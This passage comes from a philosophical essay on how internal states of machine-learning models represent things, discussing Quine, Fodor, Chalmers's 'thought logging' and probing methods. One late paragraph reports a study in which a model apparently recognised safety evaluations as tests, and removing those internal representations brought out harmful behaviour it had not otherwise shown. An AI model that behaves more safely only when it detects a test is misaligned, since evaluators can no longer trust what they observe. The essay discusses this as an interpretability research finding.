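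One reply is that similar states should stand for similar things. This applies Lewis's preference for natural properties to internal states, so it too helps against the shuffle but not against rabbit stages. Similarity to another model's states doesn't help either, because it provides only what Søgaard calls "weak" reference.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes a more ordinary version of the problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light produces the same state as a dog, the state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be correct. Comparing models can't settle which, because two copies of the snow classifier would match perfectly and misclassify the same huskies.

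Landau and Keren recommend asking what the rest of the system uses the state for, and what function it has acquired through learning or design. This explains mistakes sensibly. If a state's function is to control a gate that keeps wolves out, the system has made a mistake when a husky triggers that state. But function doesn't rule out interpretations like "undetached rabbit parts", because a gate that keeps out every undetached part of a wolf also keeps out the wolf.

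### Logging a machine's thoughts

The fullest recent proposal for interpreting a system from the inside is Chalmers's *thought logging*, which would record a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. The log of a chess program might show that it has the goal of winning, gives a queen move a probability of 0.8 of leading to a win, and adopts the goal of making that move. He thinks that knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition could be one the system believes, wants to be true, or is merely supposing.

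Chalmers traces the project to *radical interpretation*, a successor to Quine's radical translation. In 1973 Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out from a person's behaviour what they believe, want and mean. A year later Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers replaces these with computational facts, such as weights, activations and training history, and adds facts about the model's surroundings where relevant.

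The interpreter needs principles to get from these facts to a log entry. Under an *information* principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions; under a *use* principle, it represents what it leads the system to deal with. Probing relies mainly on information and intervention on use. Chalmers expects a full theory to need both, because information works less well for abstract concepts like democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

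He acknowledges that current methods are far from producing a log. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't mention the tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". Probes have to be trained for one proposition at a time, so they can't reveal a thought that nobody anticipated. The Jacobian lens, which is newer than his paper, can reveal unexpected words, but a list of words doesn't distinguish the two sentences about killing humans.

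Even if a machine has no beliefs to log, Chalmers argues, an interpreter can use broader notions that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This avoids the dispute about minds, but it doesn't establish that the log should use the word "temperature" rather than "current", the word Armstrong would prefer.

Externalism raises another objection. If Putnam is right, nobody can tell from a system's internal states alone whether its word refers to H2O or XYZ. Chalmers would either give the interpreter facts about the system's surroundings or record the content in the log as "the clear liquid around here", a description that is usually enough to explain what the system does.

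A follower of Quine would object that a thought log is a translation manual for internal states, and that two conflicting logs might fit every number in the network. Chalmers grants that choosing between interpretations requires a theory of what gives states their content, and that nobody has a complete one. He hopes that work on AI systems will help produce one. Without such a theory, a log would be most trustworthy where its entries yield testable predictions.

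### What looking inside adds

Internal evidence helps most with prediction. Suppose an investigator has photographs of wolves in the snow but none of huskies. If suppressing a snow variable changes the model's answer from "Wolf" to "Husky", he can predict that the model will mistake some huskies in snow for wolves before anyone tests it on them. This is a modest version of Carnap's general answer. The investigator should still check the prediction with a few pictures, since even the best swaps in the spider experiment failed three times in ten.

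Examining internal states can also help when a model recognises that it is being tested. During safety evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found "fake" and "fictional" among the lens's top words although the model hadn't written them. Removing the representations of these words from the model's internal states could lead to harmful behaviour that it had not otherwise shown. An investigator who worries that a model applies "harm" more cautiously in tests could compare its verdicts with and without such representations.

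A model's internal states may even help show whether the rabbit-fly is a clue to a rabbit or part of what "gavagai" means. An investigator could check whether a poor glimpse plus the fly puts the model in the same state as a clear view of a rabbit, and whether its "yes" depends on that state. If so, the fly looks more like a clue. Quine could reply that a second model might go straight from the fly to "yes" and still use the word the same way, so the difference would be in the models' wiring rather than in the meaning they share.

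That reply is hard to answer if the two models would agree in every possible case. If they would ever disagree, for example after learning that the flies had moved away from the rabbits, their dispositions differ, and a long enough series of questions could in principle reveal the difference. Analyzing a model's structure can reveal its dispositions faster than questioning it, and can cover scenes that nobody has thought to try, but it can't decide between interpretations that fit all the model's dispositions and all its internal structure.

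No one can yet replace the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" in a person's brain and then ask how many legs the animal has. Investigators may know in detail how a model classifies a wolf, but with a person they still depend mostly on the yes-or-no answer.
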